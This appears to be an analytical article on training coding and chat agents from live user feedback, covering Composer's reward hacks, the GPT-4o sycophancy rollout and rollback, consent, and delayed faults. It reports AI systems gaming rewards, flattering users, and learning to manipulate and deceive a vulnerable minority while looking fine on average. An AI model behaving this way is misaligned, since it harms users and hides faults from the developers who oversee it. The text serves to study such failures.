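Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will be less forgiving, so an attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model.

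The last point is true, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both hacks arose because it didn't. The examples give the rest of the claim mixed support. Live use produced a fall in the editing rate that the developers could see, but users' reactions didn't correct the reward on their own. The developers had to monitor the editing rate, recognise the fall as a fault and rewrite the formula. The post doesn't explain how they found the broken tool calls.

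A stronger test comes from chat. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

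Users who tried the update in a small A/B test before its full release seemed to like it. OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the behaviour was unacceptable. Wider use helped expose the fault within days, but user ratings had probably contributed to it, and the A/B test of users' preferences had failed to reveal it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

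Unlike Cursor, which used a live cycle, OpenAI added the ratings as one of several signals in its usual training and then released a finished update. It hasn't published a version of the model trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is uncertain. The case is good evidence that people can reward behaviour that is bad for them, but weaker evidence about the effects of frequent updates.

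Earlier research had shown that the problem could be worse than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained chat models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

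An average can hide such a pattern. Suppose 60% of users approve of the old model's answers. The new model manipulates the vulnerable 2%, and their approval rises to 95%, while everyone else's stays the same. Overall approval rises to 60.7%, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. To find the harm, developers would have to examine the affected conversations separately, and they may not know in advance which users to look for.

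Both cases concern chat assistants, and the users in the 2024 experiments were simulated. Coding offers some protection, because a compiler or test can expose faults in code that an easily pleased user approves. But these tools don't check everything a user might approve. An agent could earn better reactions by describing its work more confidently, and in the date-parsing session the developer thanked the agent for code that broke the import. Newer evidence from Composer shows a coding agent exploiting gaps in its reward, but not manipulating anyone.

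Users are most likely to expose a bad reward when the fault it causes is obvious and affects them soon. They will notice if the agent keeps asking questions, but they are less likely to notice a missing security check and may prefer an agent that doesn't bother them with one.

### Learning from corrections

A model can learn from a low reward that it did something wrong, but not what it should have done. *OpenClaw-RL*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a research system that also learns from the content of a user's correction. (This is not the group that trained a critic to predict code survival.) The system can train OpenClaw, an agent that runs on people's own devices, while they use it.

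The user's device sends each request to a server that runs the model. The next message from the user, or the next tool result, becomes feedback on the previous action. A second model uses this feedback to score the action several times as 1, −1 or 0, and the majority score becomes the reward. If the feedback contains a useful correction, the second model also condenses it into a short hint.

In the date-parsing session, the developer's objection might be turned into the hint "Keep the function's parameters and use the office setting." The system adds the hint to the original prompt and has the same model calculate new token probabilities. The hinted model is then the teacher in on-policy distillation, so if the hint lowers the probability of the parameter edit, training makes that edit less likely. Other likely tokens, including ones that lead to the office-setting edit, can become more probable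 even though the agent didn't write them.

This addresses one weakness of recorded rewards, because the correction is evidence about an action the agent didn't take. But that evidence is still only the user's opinion. Nobody has run the alternative, so the hint can't show that the office setting will break the nightly import. The agent could also learn a rule that doesn't apply elsewhere, since the maintainers of another project may be happy for it to add parameters.

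Users react to an agent's work more often than they correct it. A reaction such as "Thanks, looks good" provides a reward but no hint, so Wang and colleagues combine rewards and hints in one loss. Poor hints can make training unstable, so when there are several candidates, the system chooses the one whose most probable tokens overlap most with those to which the model already gives high probability. It also limits how much any token can affect the update.

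The researchers simulated people from different professions using OpenClaw for their work. The agent adapted to each person's preferences in about 10.3 sessions, which was more efficient than methods that stored memories or gradually revised the agent's skills. This supports personalising an agent by updating the model's weights. But the test compared ways of adapting an agent, not fresh feedback with archived feedback, so it doesn't isolate the value of live data. Because the users were simulated, it also doesn't show how real people's reactions would change as the agent changed.

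Cursor used a similar hint method for Composer 2.5, but during simulated training. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor added a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards the response it gave with the reminder. One bad call among hundreds would hardly affect the final reward, so the hint gave a much clearer signal about the mistake.

Learning from corrections doesn't require live training either. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training a shopping assistant on real interaction logs, using what people bought and what they wrote next. "Online" in the title refers to the source of the feedback, and the logs could still be off-policy for the model being trained.

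### Fast feedback and late faults

In a sandbox, developers can run many attempts at the same task and compare them. A live user normally sees one response and reacts once. RLinf points out that GRPO doesn't work with this kind of feedback, because there is no group of responses to the same request. A poor reaction is also ambiguous, since it might mean that the agent did badly, that the request was difficult or that the user was in a hurry. Large batches reduce this noise but don't correct a bias shared by most users, such as a preference for confident answers.

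Live training also favours outcomes that arrive quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, which fits easily into a five-hour cycle. The import fault takes a month to appear, long after the developer's thanks would have helped to train later versions.

Developers could wait for later outcomes and add the penalty when a fault appears. But the agent that caused it would then be many versions old, so the corrected session would be off-policy data, and the current agent may no longer behave in the same way. Fast feedback comes from a recent policy but may reward faulty work before the faults appear. A training system could use a large batch of recent reactions to adjust ordinary behaviour and a smaller archive of serious faults for tests and corrective examples.

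This tension will probably grow as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect people to return to a background agent only every few hours, or less often. They think the feedback will be clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But there will be less of it, and the developers may have released another version before it arrives.

### Consent and missing users

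To learn from live coding, a company needs access to prompts, actions and often code. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customer data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and use them to train its models. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* quotes this clause in full.

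According to Cursor's website, Privacy Mode is on by default for Enterprise teams, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off. This protects confidential code but makes the feedback less representative. If large companies mostly keep the setting on, Composer will learn more from individuals and small teams. It may get little feedback on problems common in large, private codebases, even though people in those companies also use it.

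The person who agrees to share a session may not own everything in it. The developer in the date-parsing example can control sharing through a setting in the editor, but the spreadsheets contain customers' invoices and the parser may belong to an employer. Removing names and passwords before training would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't settle who had the right to agree to share the material.

Withdrawing consent has limited effect. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, keeps the detailed data that users share for one year and may continue to train on it during that time, even if they stop sharing. It may also keep using a model trained on the data after deleting the data. In a live system with a new version every five hours, a user who changes their mind after a week could find that more than 30 later versions build on the one trained on their session.

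Permission to use someone's data is also different from permission to test a new model on them. A person might gladly share old sessions but still want a well-tested agent for current work. RLinf suggests starting live training with users who opt in to experiments. After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI planned an additional opt-in testing phase before some releases, but didn't say how often it would use this phase.

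### What a rollback can undo

Even a short update cycle can expose many people to a faulty version. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 25 to 33 million in the 1.5 to 2 hours between updates. If every user had the new version and one request in a million produced a harmful suggestion, Tab would make about 25 to 33 harmful suggestions per cycle. A person still has to accept each Tab suggestion, but an agent that can run commands may cause damage before anyone sees what it is doing.

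Cursor has more control in its sandboxes than in live use. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a service that checks the agents' internet traffic and blocks requests that break its rules. Each environment also runs on its own virtual machine, which the company can copy or restore. A live agent works with the access its user has given it, and a customer's database may have changed in ways that no snapshot covers.

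The tests between updates reduce the risk, but they can miss a gradual change. Suppose each update lowers the editing rate by 0.5%, too little for the tests to detect. After 50 updates, or about ten days, the rate will have fallen by 22%. Developers would miss this trend if they compared each version only with the one before it, so they also need to compare new versions with a fixed older one. The Composer 2 developers had separate tests for unwanted edits, ambiguous requests and interruptions, which could help catch a problem like the one with clarifying questions.

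When a bad version gets through, returning to the previous weights may take time. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. By then, users had spent several days with the sycophantic model.

In live training, developers also have to fix the reward and decide what to do with the sessions the bad version produced. If they restore the old weights but leave the reward unchanged, the next updates may lead to the same behaviour. If they delete all the bad sessions, they lose examples of what to avoid, much as Cursor did when it discarded the broken tool calls. Restoring the model also can't recover a user's files that the agent deleted or recall an email it sent.
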